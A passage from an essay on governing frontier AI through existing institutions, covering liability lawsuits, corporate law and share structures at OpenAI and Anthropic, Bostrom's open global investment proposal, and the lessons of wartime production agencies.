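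Causation will often be harder to prove. If a gang uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer will say that the criminals caused the damage and could have carried out the attack without its model. During the dispute over Fable, Anthropic found that at least eight other models could produce the one attack demonstration at issue. Evidence like that could defeat a claim in court even if all those models were dangerously easy to misuse. The hospital may also not know which model the gang used. Strict liability would not help it here, since the plaintiff still has to prove causation.

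Parties to a lawsuit must give each other relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. No American agency has a general power to demand as much from a frontier developer. Discovery in *Bartz* revealed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. But courts often keep such documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the most revealing evidence becomes public.

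Courts also don't need a political majority to act. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued in June. The new suits cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa's includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Three months after OpenAI confirmed the incident, judges had a case about a danger that Congress was still debating. The same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

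This freedom from politics has drawbacks. The nine state cases will go forward in nine courts, which may disagree about the same conduct and leave developers with conflicting rules that no legislature chose. Judges will also see only the harms that somebody brings to court. If a test exposed a million people to danger but hurt none of them, nobody would have an ordinary claim for damages, though a state might still sue if the company had lied about it.

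Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on others without paying for them. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, considers Weil's regime compatible with avoiding heavy regulation now while governments build the capacity to regulate later.

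Under current law, "gap-filler" is the more accurate description. Weil's system needs compulsory insurance, which courts cannot create, and punitive damages on a scale they may never be allowed to award. Without those, courts can still do a good deal about harms that recur, have identifiable victims and cost less than the company is worth, such as those caused by a chatbot that endangers teenagers. A pandemic that a model could help someone start does not fit that description.

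## Corporate law and share ownership

A company's managers and, above them, its board of directors decide whether to release a dangerous model or hold it back. Corporate law, which already applies to every AI company, determines who picks the directors, what they may consider, and who can challenge them. Courts usually step in after someone has been hurt, but a board can meet and stop a release the same afternoon, without a public comment period or a Senate vote.

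### What directors owe, and to whom

Many of the largest American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware's corporate law governs them wherever they have offices. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and oversee the business. Directors must inform themselves before deciding (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). If they do both, judges will rarely second-guess the decision. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if they think the directors have breached a duty. Shareholders also vote on mergers and changes to the charter, the founding document that sets out the company's purpose and the votes attached to each class of share.

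An ordinary board therefore has a lot of freedom to be careful. Directors who delay a model by six weeks to fix a fault can say that an accident would have cost the company more. They face more legal risk if they admit that profit had nothing to do with the delay. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's two controlling shareholders had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. They had openly said that its purpose was to preserve the site's community spirit, not to benefit shareholders.

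A public benefit corporation largely avoids this problem. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

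The extra duty lets directors sacrifice profit but puts little pressure on them to do so. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that every sensible person would reject it. Directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they are supposed to weigh, so those outsiders cannot sue. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require more. Anthropic cites this lack of accountability to the public as a reason for adding a trust to its structure. Benefit status is also easy to give up, because the statute requires no special majority to remove it. Elon Musk's xAI, a Nevada company, dropped its benefit status in 2024.

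### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, makes the fullest case for relying on corporate law. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He proposes that companies should develop it under five conditions:

1. People and governments all over the world can buy shares, and the companies encourage them to.
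2. Legal and political safeguards make it hard for any government to expropriate the company, meaning to seize it or its profits.
3. The company's internal governance is stronger than usual, for example with a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight.
4. A government sets the rules for responsible development, or enters a partnership with the company.
5. States add international agreements to whatever extent is desirable and feasible.

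He illustrates this with an American "AGI Corp" that has three classes of share, carrying one, ten and a thousand votes. Anyone could buy the first class, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two. No country's investors could hold more than perhaps 20 percent. To deter seizure, the company might put data centres in several countries, or even give foreign governments cryptographic keys so that enough of them acting together could shut down the American data centres. A US president seems very unlikely to agree to that last measure.

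The model comes in two versions, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them. In the single-company version, the host government helps one developer get far ahead through subsidies, limits on its rivals' access to chips, and a waiver of competition law. The leader could then pause to work on safety without being overtaken. In the several-company version, competition continues much as it does now, and if one developer holds back a harmful product, a rival may sell it instead.

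He gives three reasons for the model. Property rights and company law are well established, so they may hold up better than new rules written for AGI. Wide ownership gives powerful people a reason to protect the company, offers rival states a share of the profits and some control, and spreads the benefits further than a national project would. Finally, the model could realistically be adopted, because it requires little of current leaders and can begin at once, whereas international bodies with real powers have taken years to set up.

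The third reason applies mainly to the several-company version. To suppress every developer but one, a government would need new laws or a drastic use of old ones, and would have to defeat some of the richest companies in the world. Bostrom writes that the status quo already approximates his model, but it resembles the version in which several companies race.

He also concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow in a fast takeoff, where AI passes quickly from human ability to far beyond it. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgement because nobody can run it by issuing regulations. He proposes bringing government into the company through regular meetings with a task force, resident officials or an oversight board. The outcome would then depend heavily on who held the key posts at the critical time, though corporate law does settle who appoints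 the people on the company's side.

### How unequal is share ownership?

Bostrom argues, using the Gini coefficient, that open shareholding would be fairer to the world than an American government project. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. The calculation ranks the world's people from the smallest holding to the largest and plots the share of the total that the first 10 percent own, the first 20 percent, and so on. The coefficient is 1 minus twice the area under that curve.

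If all Americans, 4.2 percent of the world's people, held equal shares in a national project and everyone else held none, the Gini coefficient for ownership would be 0.958. The Lorenz curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8 percent of the population and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be 0.042 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.021, and the coefficient is one minus twice that area. For global stock ownership, Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. He starts from a published figure of 0.889 for all wealth and raises it because financial assets are more concentrated.

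His arithmetic is right, but the gap is small. If a fraction of the population holds equal shares and the rest hold none, the coefficient is 1 minus that fraction. A coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 therefore corresponds to 8 to 10 percent of people owning everything equally. That is about twice as many people as in the national project, but about nine tenths of humanity would still own nothing.

The comparison also assumes that a national project would share nothing abroad. If the United States divided 5 percent of the benefits equally among foreigners, the coefficient would fall to 0.908, in the middle of Bostrom's range. He correctly points out that taxes on AI companies would also spread their profits more widely, but a government could choose to share the benefits widely under either arrangement.

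A larger difficulty is that the estimate covers only money, while Bostrom's argument is also about influence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that seven founders control 50.1 percent of Anthropic's votes on general shareholder matters. Even if the other 49.9 percent were spread as widely as the world's stocks, the coefficient for votes would be about the same as for the national project.

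| Arrangement | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American project, equal stakes for Americans only | 0.958 |
| The same project, with 5 percent of benefits going abroad | 0.908 |
| Global stock ownership, Bostrom's estimate | 0.90–0.92 |
| Votes, with 50.1 percent held by seven people and the rest spread like stocks | 0.95–0.96 |

The coefficient also doesn't reflect that a bare majority of votes wins every time. Seven people with 50.1 percent can decide anything that a majority vote settles, whereas no small group of Americans could decide anything alone in the idealised national project. Bostrom fairly objects that equal influence for all Americans is optimistic, since even Harry Truman, as vice president, did not learn of the atomic bomb project until Franklin Roosevelt died. But the share register of a company with a controlling group is also a poor guide to who is in charge.

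Companies without founders' shares also have concentrated voting power. The asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. Bostrom likens them to elected representatives, but the comparison is loose because people seldom choose an index fund for how it will vote on AI safety.

### Can a foreign government sue?

Bostrom lists several ways other governments could influence an American AI company, including suing in American courts if the company is a public benefit corporation and neglects its mission. He doesn't mention section 367 of the Delaware statute, which restricts these suits to shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

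The required stake differs enormously between companies. OpenAI was unlisted when it restructured in October 2025, at a valuation of about $500 billion, so a foreign government would have needed a stake of about $10 billion and someone willing to sell it. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Almost any government, a charity, or a few hundred citizens acting together could afford that. If they sued on the company's behalf, they would generally also need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision.

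Bostrom is right that foreign governments could sue a listed company, but they would rarely win, because the plaintiff would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or had made a choice no sensible person could defend. A board that heard a safety team's warnings, discussed them and released the model anyway would probably win. The government would also be suing as an investor, so harm to its citizens would not give it a case under this statute.

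### Power over people who own no shares

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought, objects that corporate governance was not designed or tested for controlling political power. In its scenario, a developer's AI improves so fast that the company becomes, in effect, a world government. The chief executive might then outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who represent a small fraction of society.

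Corporate governance has had one large test of this kind, and the result supports Forethought's worry. The East India Company, a London trading company with an elected board, gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, but Bengal's inhabitants had no vote at its meetings. Within a few years a famine killed a vast number of people there, while the company kept collecting revenue. Parliament passed its first serious law to control the company in 1773, and the Crown did not take over its territories until 1858.

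Bostrom answers that a company and its host government would check each other, since a private project would need approval from both, while a nationalised one needs only the government's. Forethought partly agrees, considering a private company less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the state starts with far more force and can step in. But it expects the state to do so, which would produce a government project anyway, set up in haste and without other countries. The check works only while the government can still overpower the company, and it would be weakest in a fast takeoff, where Bostrom most wants it.

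A more familiar objection concerns shareholder primacy, the principle that directors should serve shareholders first. Shareholders profit from a risky release, but everyone bears the risk. Bostrom replies that a catastrophe would hurt shareholders too, so they would care about more than dividends. How much they would care depends on the size of their holdings.

Suppose an early release would raise a company's value by 1 percent and add a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. American regulators commonly value a life saved at around $13 million, which puts the cost of that risk to one person at $13,000. A shareholder with $100,000 in the company gains $1,000 from the release and should vote against it. One with $10 million gains $100,000 and, thinking only of himself, would vote for it. The break-even holding is $1.3 million, though it would be higher for rich people who value their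 own lives more. None of these shareholders has a financial reason to count the eight million expected deaths among everyone else. Wide ownership would therefore make a company more cautious, but only if the small shareholders had enough votes to affect the decision.

The poorest people would own no shares. For someone living on $3 a day, one Anthropic share at the offer price cost four weeks' income. Bostrom calls this inequity unfortunate and asks, "compared to what?" The same people would probably have even less influence over an American government project or a company open only to a few rich investors. Governments, religious bodies and charities could also buy shares on their behalf.

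That is a good reply to anyone who prefers those two alternatives. It compares one real arrangement with another, as Demsetz demanded. It is less persuasive against a company under much stricter public control, which would also be a real arrangement and which Bostrom's fourth condition allows. His model is compatible with almost any amount of regulation, so the case for it is little help in deciding how much regulation there should be.

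### OpenAI and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later set up a for-profit business under the charity's control. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it clearly had the legal power to do. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Neither group had a vote, but they prevailed, and Altman was back within five days under a mostly new board.

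In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to free its business from the charity that controlled it. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan, it called for a typical public benefit corporation and an entirely separate non-profit whose philanthropy had no explicit connection to AI safety. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it operated, could go to court to stop the plan.

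They used that position to bargain. In October 2025, after more than a year of review, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced that she would not object to OpenAI's revised recapitalization plan (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before, records that the non-profit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the main commitments to Delaware are that the non-profit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, the company must put safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, and the attorney general gets advance notice of major governance changes.

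The non-profit's safety committee can also stop the release of a product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion (Route Fifty, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Microsoft's share was 27 percent (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025). Control therefore doesn't follow ownership, since Microsoft has the larger stake but does not choose the board.

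Two officials used charity law, which is centuries older than AI, to add a safety duty to the governance of a frontier developer that had planned to do without one. They needed no new statute or agency, which makes this some of the best evidence that an existing institution can do real good now.

Critics still have reason to doubt the non-profit's control. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. Its one famous attempt to do so, in 2023, failed. The settlement also required only two of the non-profit's directors to be from outside the company's board, and gave the non-profit a year to find them. The other directors can sit on both boards, and so supervise themselves. The attorneys general had this leverage over OpenAI only because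 it started as a charity, which Anthropic and Google did not.

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran a competitor, sued in federal court in August 2024 to enforce its original mission. A judge refused in March 2025 to block the conversion while the case went on, and OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. In May 2026, seven months after the change he had wanted to prevent, a jury rejected his $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Officials who could object before the transaction closed had far more influence than Musk, though his interest in a rival company also made him a less than ideal guardian of the public good.

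### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering tests Bostrom's model more directly than OpenAI's restructuring does, because it let ordinary investors buy part of a leading developer.

Anthropic's public shareholders bought a share of its profits but no control over the company. Their Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues. The other 50.1 percent belongs to a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders own. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. They would keep their voting majority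 after giving it away, and will lose it only when fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days.

Another single share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they use the share to elect most of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect a growing proportion of the board. In October the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty.

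| Who | What they decide | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Most of the directors | Set strategy or run the company from day to day |
| Founders | The other directors and general shareholder votes | Choose a board majority by themselves |
| Public shareholders | Very little while the founders agree | Outvote the founders |
| Amazon, Google and other partners with Class N shares | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Vote on directors |

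On paper, the trust could stop a reckless chief executive by electing directors willing to dismiss him. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that trustees do not approve individual product decisions, so their influence runs mainly through their choice of directors. The trust therefore has to fill its seats promptly. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted four seats for the trust on a board of seven, but one was vacant, which left the trust without a working majority. The remaining directors could split three to three, and the chief executive would then break the tie.

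Insiders may also be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can do so if the employees, who have their own class of voting shares, agree. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to resign, and Anthropic's charter seems to allow a similar result through a more orderly process. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The trustees also choose their own successors, so the public cannot vote them out.

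These arrangements insulate Anthropic from its shareholders, which The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported as a purpose of the founders' share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. People worried about shareholder primacy have reason to welcome this. But the clauses that protect directors from impatient investors also protect them from everybody else, and even a foreign government that bought every Class A share would lose the vote, so wide ownership would not spread control.

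The arrangement does not fit Bostrom's hopes for rival states very well. His model allows profits and votes to be partly separate, but he wanted both spread widely so that foreign powers would have some say and less reason to race. The US government can also block foreign purchases that would bring control, and sometimes purchases of large minority stakes. During the export-control dispute in June, foreigners temporarily lost access to two of Anthropic's models. In such a case, a Canadian pension fund could own part of Anthropic while the fund's staff were forbidden to use the company's best product.

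Anthropic has also put about 5 percent of its stock, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a public benefit fund. This resembles Bostrom's suggestion that organisations with a mission to benefit humanity should hold a significant stake, but he wanted them to be independent, and this fund is Anthropic's own. The fund's shares carry no general vote.

Shareholders are only one source of pressure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that using AI to build better AI is central to its plans, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that, apart from steps such as admitting outside evaluators, the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A board protected from its own investors can still fear losing to OpenAI and Google, which Anthropic's charter does not bind.

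## Wartime agencies in the two world wars

A company that fears its rivals has less reason to resist a halt that applies to them too. In 1942 the United States stopped all its car makers from producing civilian cars. Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, took charge of the new War Production Board on 16 January, and the last civilian car of the war came off the line on 10 February. Five years earlier the industry had made 4.7 million cars, more than the rest of the world combined.

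Both world wars forced governments to take control of large and technically difficult industries quickly. If new institutions take as long to build as stated in premise 2, the war agencies should have come too late to matter. If existing institutions can do real good (premise 3), we should see signs of it in the years before the new agencies worked properly.

### Roosevelt's six attempts

President Franklin Roosevelt created six central bodies for war production in less than four years. According to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996), their recurring fault was that only the president could settle a dispute between powerful agencies, and he was usually too busy to do so.

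| Body | Created | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| War Resources Board | August 1939 | Could only advise, and closed within four months |
| Advisory Commission | May 1940 | Seven advisers and no head |
| Office of Production Management | January 1941 | Two heads and little control over civilian production |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | August 1941 | Losers could appeal to cabinet secretaries and the president |
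| War Production Board | January 1942 | Left the buying of weapons to the Army and Navy |
| Office of War Mobilization | May 1943 | Came only six months before war production peaked |

Roosevelt resisted calls to put one person in charge. He said the Office of Production Management had no need of a "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat", and had William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman run it jointly. Businessmen who wanted a decision could spend weeks going from one of its divisions to another. The next board made matters more confusing, because Nelson ran it and it gave Knudsen's office its orders, yet Nelson worked under Knudsen, who was also a member of the board.

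The War Production Board had much stronger powers. Nelson could compel any manufacturer to accept a war order and could requisition property. The staff he inherited grew from 6,000 to 18,000 in six months. But he let the Army and Navy keep placing their own contracts, so he had limited control over what they ordered. A Senate committee under Harry Truman thought he should have taken over the buying. Gropman doubts that he could have, since the services had bought their own weapons for generations and would have resisted him in the middle of a war.

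James Byrnes, who had left the Supreme Court to manage the wartime economy, succeeded at the Office of War Mobilization with an initial staff of ten. He left the work to the existing agencies and settled disputes between them, and Roosevelt refused to overrule him. When the Navy tried to go around him, the president forwarded its memos to Byrnes to answer.

Some of this delay was political. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of the government's 1946 official history, argues that the strong central direction people demanded in 1940 was neither essential nor possible before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Gropman is less forgiving and thinks better organisation might have ended the war sooner.

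The lead time in premise 2 therefore depends on what counts as a working institution. Roosevelt could open an office within days of deciding to, but he took three years to get from the Advisory Commission to a body that could enforce its decisions. The White House's current AI task force resembles his early attempts in that it has two heads and its main planned product so far is a report. If it follows the same course, its first design will need replacing.

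The early bodies still achieved something. In March 1941, the Office of Production Management ordered aluminium producers to put defence orders first, and soon extended similar controls to copper, steel and rubber. At 1943 costs, munitions output rose from $2.8 billion in 1940 to $8.5 billion in 1941 and $31.6 billion in 1942, all before Byrnes took his new job. Congress deserves part of the credit, because it voted $10.5 billion for munitions contracts in the second half of 1940.

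### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The early agencies controlled materials with priority ratings. Officials rated each contract, and manufacturers had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders. No official wanted to be blamed for delaying a tank, so nearly everything became A-1. The agencies then split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added ratings above those.

New grades could not solve the problem, because a rating ranks orders without limiting the total amount ordered. Suppose mills can make 100 tonnes of steel and officials have given the top rating to orders for 130 tonnes. The ratings do not determine which 30 tonnes of orders go unfilled, so a shipyard may get all its steel while the factory making its engines gets none.

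The War Production Board first tried to ration materials itself, plant by plant. Under this system, the Production Requirements Plan, some 10,000 of the larger contractors had to report their needs and stocks to Washington. Industrialists and the Army attacked it as unworkable, and the board did not have enough staff to run it. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board from the military side, replaced it with the Controlled Materials Plan, which he announced in November 1942. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium, and allowed officials to add other materials. It worked in six steps:

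1. Contractors listed how much metal went into each ship, gun or aircraft. The agencies that needed the goods, such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, added up these lists and told the board what they wanted.
2. The board estimated how much metal the mills could supply.
3. A committee of the board divided the supply among the agencies.
4. Each agency cut its programme to fit its share, then divided the share among its main contractors.
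5. The contractors passed part of their allotments down to their suppliers. Every order carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.
6. The mills filled orders that had a number and reported their shipments to the board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July, by which time fourteen agencies were receiving quarterly allotments, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). In the last quarter of that year, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, but the board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The board allotted 16.7 million, and the agencies passed on only 15.9 million to their contractors. The board no longer had to decide how much steel each supplier should have for goods made to order for one agency. It still made allotments directly to firms that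 sold to many buyers on the open market.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, argue that the plan came too late to have won the production war, as many historians have claimed it did. Rockoff had credited the plan in earlier work. Monthly figures show that munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Their statistical tests find a sharp acceleration in January 1942 and a slowdown around the end of 1943, but no acceleration attributable to the plan. By then the mills had little trouble meeting demand, and copper output had already peaked.

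Their alternative explanation is that factories take time to build and that firms rushed into war work because it paid well. For example, the aluminium company Alcoa had been slow to expand but built new plants once the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk.

This is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the boom, but it does not show that central control was useless. *Full Tide of War*, another part of the official history, gives much of the credit to cuts in the services' demands. In February 1942 the Army's supply programme for the year stood at $62 billion. By November the War Production Board had pressed the Army to cut it to $31 billion, roughly what industry delivered. Without such cuts, factories would have held half-finished goods while waiting for parts that other factories had no steel to make. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's tests of the plan's effect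 on output cannot separate out the effect of these earlier cuts.

The plan resembles proposals to govern AI by controlling chips, because it let a few officials influence a whole economy through a small number of inputs. But ships with plenty of steel sometimes waited for valves and motors, which the plan did not allot, and the board had to set up a separate system to schedule the production of parts. A regulator that rationed only chips would likewise have no control over better training methods, which let developers do more with the chips they have.

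### New agencies on old foundations

The war agencies could not have worked without much older bodies, although almost all of the agencies were new and could be cited as evidence for building new institutions. According to a wartime handbook from the Office for Emergency Management, the president created the defence agencies by executive authority, without an act of Congress. But he had statutes to build on. The Advisory Commission of 1940 had its legal basis in a 1916 law, according to *Federal Government Agencies*, a list of the agencies' legal origins. A 1939 statute had given the president more freedom to reorganise the executive branch, and Congress added the main powers over materials in the War Powers Acts after Pearl Harbor. Existing firms made the weapons under contract, often in factories paid for by a government lender that had been founded in 1932.

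Price control also relied on old institutions. Roosevelt set up the Office of Price Administration by executive order in April 1941, but it had little power to enforce its ceilings until Congress passed the Emergency Price Control Act in January 1942. Under the Act, the price administrator was to set maximum prices that were "generally fair and equitable" and would serve the law's purposes, including preventing inflation. Sellers who thought a ceiling was unlawful had to protest to the administrator within 60 days and then go to a special court, which Congress staffed with serving federal judges.

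Albert Yakus, a Massachusetts meat dealer, was convicted of selling beef above the price ceiling. He argued that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the administrator who set the ceiling, and that he should have been able to challenge the ceiling at his criminal trial. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. The majority held that Congress had given the administrator a clear enough standard for a court to check whether he had followed it.

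A statute for an AI regulator could copy this arrangement, with a broad standard, rules issued quickly and a single court for challenges. This would be riskier today. In *Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch urged courts to examine such broad grants of power more strictly, and an AI regulator would probably be permanent, unlike the wartime law.

### Shells in 1915 and radar in 1940

Britain set up a wartime ministry faster than Roosevelt found a workable board. In May 1915 *The Times* blamed a failed attack in France on a shortage of shells. The scandal helped bring down the Liberal government, and a coalition replaced it that month. Parliament created the Ministry of Munitions on 9 June, 26 days after the report, with David Lloyd George as minister. By early July it had passed a second Act that let him limit an arms factory's profits, ban strikes there and stop its workers leaving without permission.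 The ministry had about 65,000 staff by the end of the war. British factories made about 6,000 machine guns in 1915 and about 120,000 in 1918.

The ministry is the best counterexample to premise 2 in either war, because it had a statute, compulsory powers and a capable leader within two months. This was possible because Parliament already existed, and a British government with a majority can pass a law in days. The ministry also received credit for some of the War Office's work, since the War Office had already ordered many of the shells that arrived in the ministry's first months. In the rush to produce more, factories made many shells that failed to explode on the Somme in 1916.

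The United States did worse in the same war. According to the U.S. Army, its supply bureaus competed with one another and jammed the railways. President Woodrow Wilson set up the War Industries Board in July 1917 to coordinate them, but the board had little control until March 1918, when he strengthened it and put Bernard Baruch in charge. When the war ended eight months later, American troops still relied largely on French and British weapons. In the timing model's terms, the window closed before the new institution had done much good.

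Scientific research is a closer parallel to AI, because the government needed knowledge it did not have. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed a weapons research committee to Roosevelt, who approved it within weeks. The committee could pay for research but had trouble getting inventions from the laboratory into production. A year later Roosevelt placed it under a larger agency run by Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which also covered medicine.

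Bush built few laboratories. His office signed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies, worth about half a billion dollars, and the researchers mostly stayed at their own institutions. Their work included radar and a fuse that set off a shell when it came near an aircraft. An AI agency could likewise turn to universities for expertise, paying them to develop tests for dangerous abilities. But Bush and his contractors both wanted the radar to work, while many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that a regulator would have to inspect, and those companies do not always gain from an accurate test.

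### What the speed cost

Bush's office also directed early research on the atomic bomb, which the Army took over in 1942 and 1943 as the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $2 billion, and Congress voted most of that without knowing what it was for. Truman's committee noticed the spending in 1943 but dropped its questions when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked it to. A few congressional leaders learned of the bomb in early 1944. *General Priorities Program*, part of the project's own history, describes how the project obtained materials through the War Production Board's normal systems, with higher ratings for critical orders. The supply system worked well, but almost nobody outside the project could question its purpose. In July 1945 dozens of the project's scientists signed a petition urging restraint in the bomb's use, but it never reached Truman, who was by then president.

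Secrecy had a good justification while Germany might have been building a bomb. A government that took over a frontier AI project could use the same justification, and legislators would again struggle to tell whether secrecy was protecting the country or the officials in charge.

The new agencies also depended on businessmen, who knew how factories worked but had their own interests. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the price office, ordered cuts in car production to save steel for defence. The industrialists in the Office of Production Management wanted to keep making cars for a booming market and disputed his authority. Roosevelt gave them control of civilian supply the next month, although the government began to reduce car production that autumn. About 100 large firms eventually received most of the war contracts, and by the height of the war, corporate profits after tax had more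 than doubled. Stimson accepted this as necessary to get companies to cooperate, saying that "you've got to let business make money out of the process".

The courts failed most seriously where they deferred to the military. In February 1942 Roosevelt authorised commanders to exclude people from parts of the country, and Congress made it a crime to disobey their orders. The Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and held them in camps. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the Army's claim of military necessity and upheld, by six votes to three, Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in his home area. A federal judge threw out the conviction in 1983, after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld evidence that contradicted the Army's claim.

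The Supreme Court decided both *Yakus* and *Korematsu* in 1944. A judge who defers to officials because a matter is urgent and technical will side with them whether they are right or wrong. This is a risk with AI, where the evidence for an emergency order may be secret. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons, and a deferential court would have had little basis for testing those reasons.

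### Restraint in wartime

The war agencies had advantages that an AI regulator will lack. After Pearl Harbor most Americans agreed on who the enemy was. Money was almost unlimited, and by 1944 more than half the workers in manufacturing, mining and construction were on military contracts, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. The government mainly wanted production, which it could buy and count. Much of AI governance consists of stopping companies from doing something profitable, and if it works, there may be no visible result to count.

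The war agencies also restrained people. In April 1942 the Office of Price Administration froze most prices at their March levels, and over the next year it rationed petrol, shoes, meat and processed food through thousands of local boards, staffed largely by volunteers. The cost of living had been rising quickly, but between April 1943 and September 1945 it rose only 4.8 percent, or about 2 percent a year. Black markets and falling quality hid some of the real increase, and prices jumped after most of the controls ended in 1946. Still, officials had restrained millions of sellers at once. An AI regulator would have only a few frontier developers to watch, but few outsiders can see what a developer does in its own data centre, whereas a shopper can see when a butcher overcharges.

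In October 1941, before the United States entered the war, the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, one of the failed designs, stopped nonessential building and banned copper from almost all civilian products. A government with a clumsy institution and a divided public was therefore able to restrain profitable industries, at least when its leaders could point to a war abroad.

Most manufacturers who lost their civilian business could turn to military work. Car makers produced $11 billion worth of aircraft and parts, and more than half of all aircraft engines. Gold mines are a better comparison for an AI company ordered to stop, because the government had no other use for them. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most of them to free workers and equipment for more useful mines. It paid the owners nothing, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that they were not entitled to compensation.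 A government can evidently shut down a legal and profitable industry without compensating its owners, but gold mine owners had far less political influence than AI companies have now.

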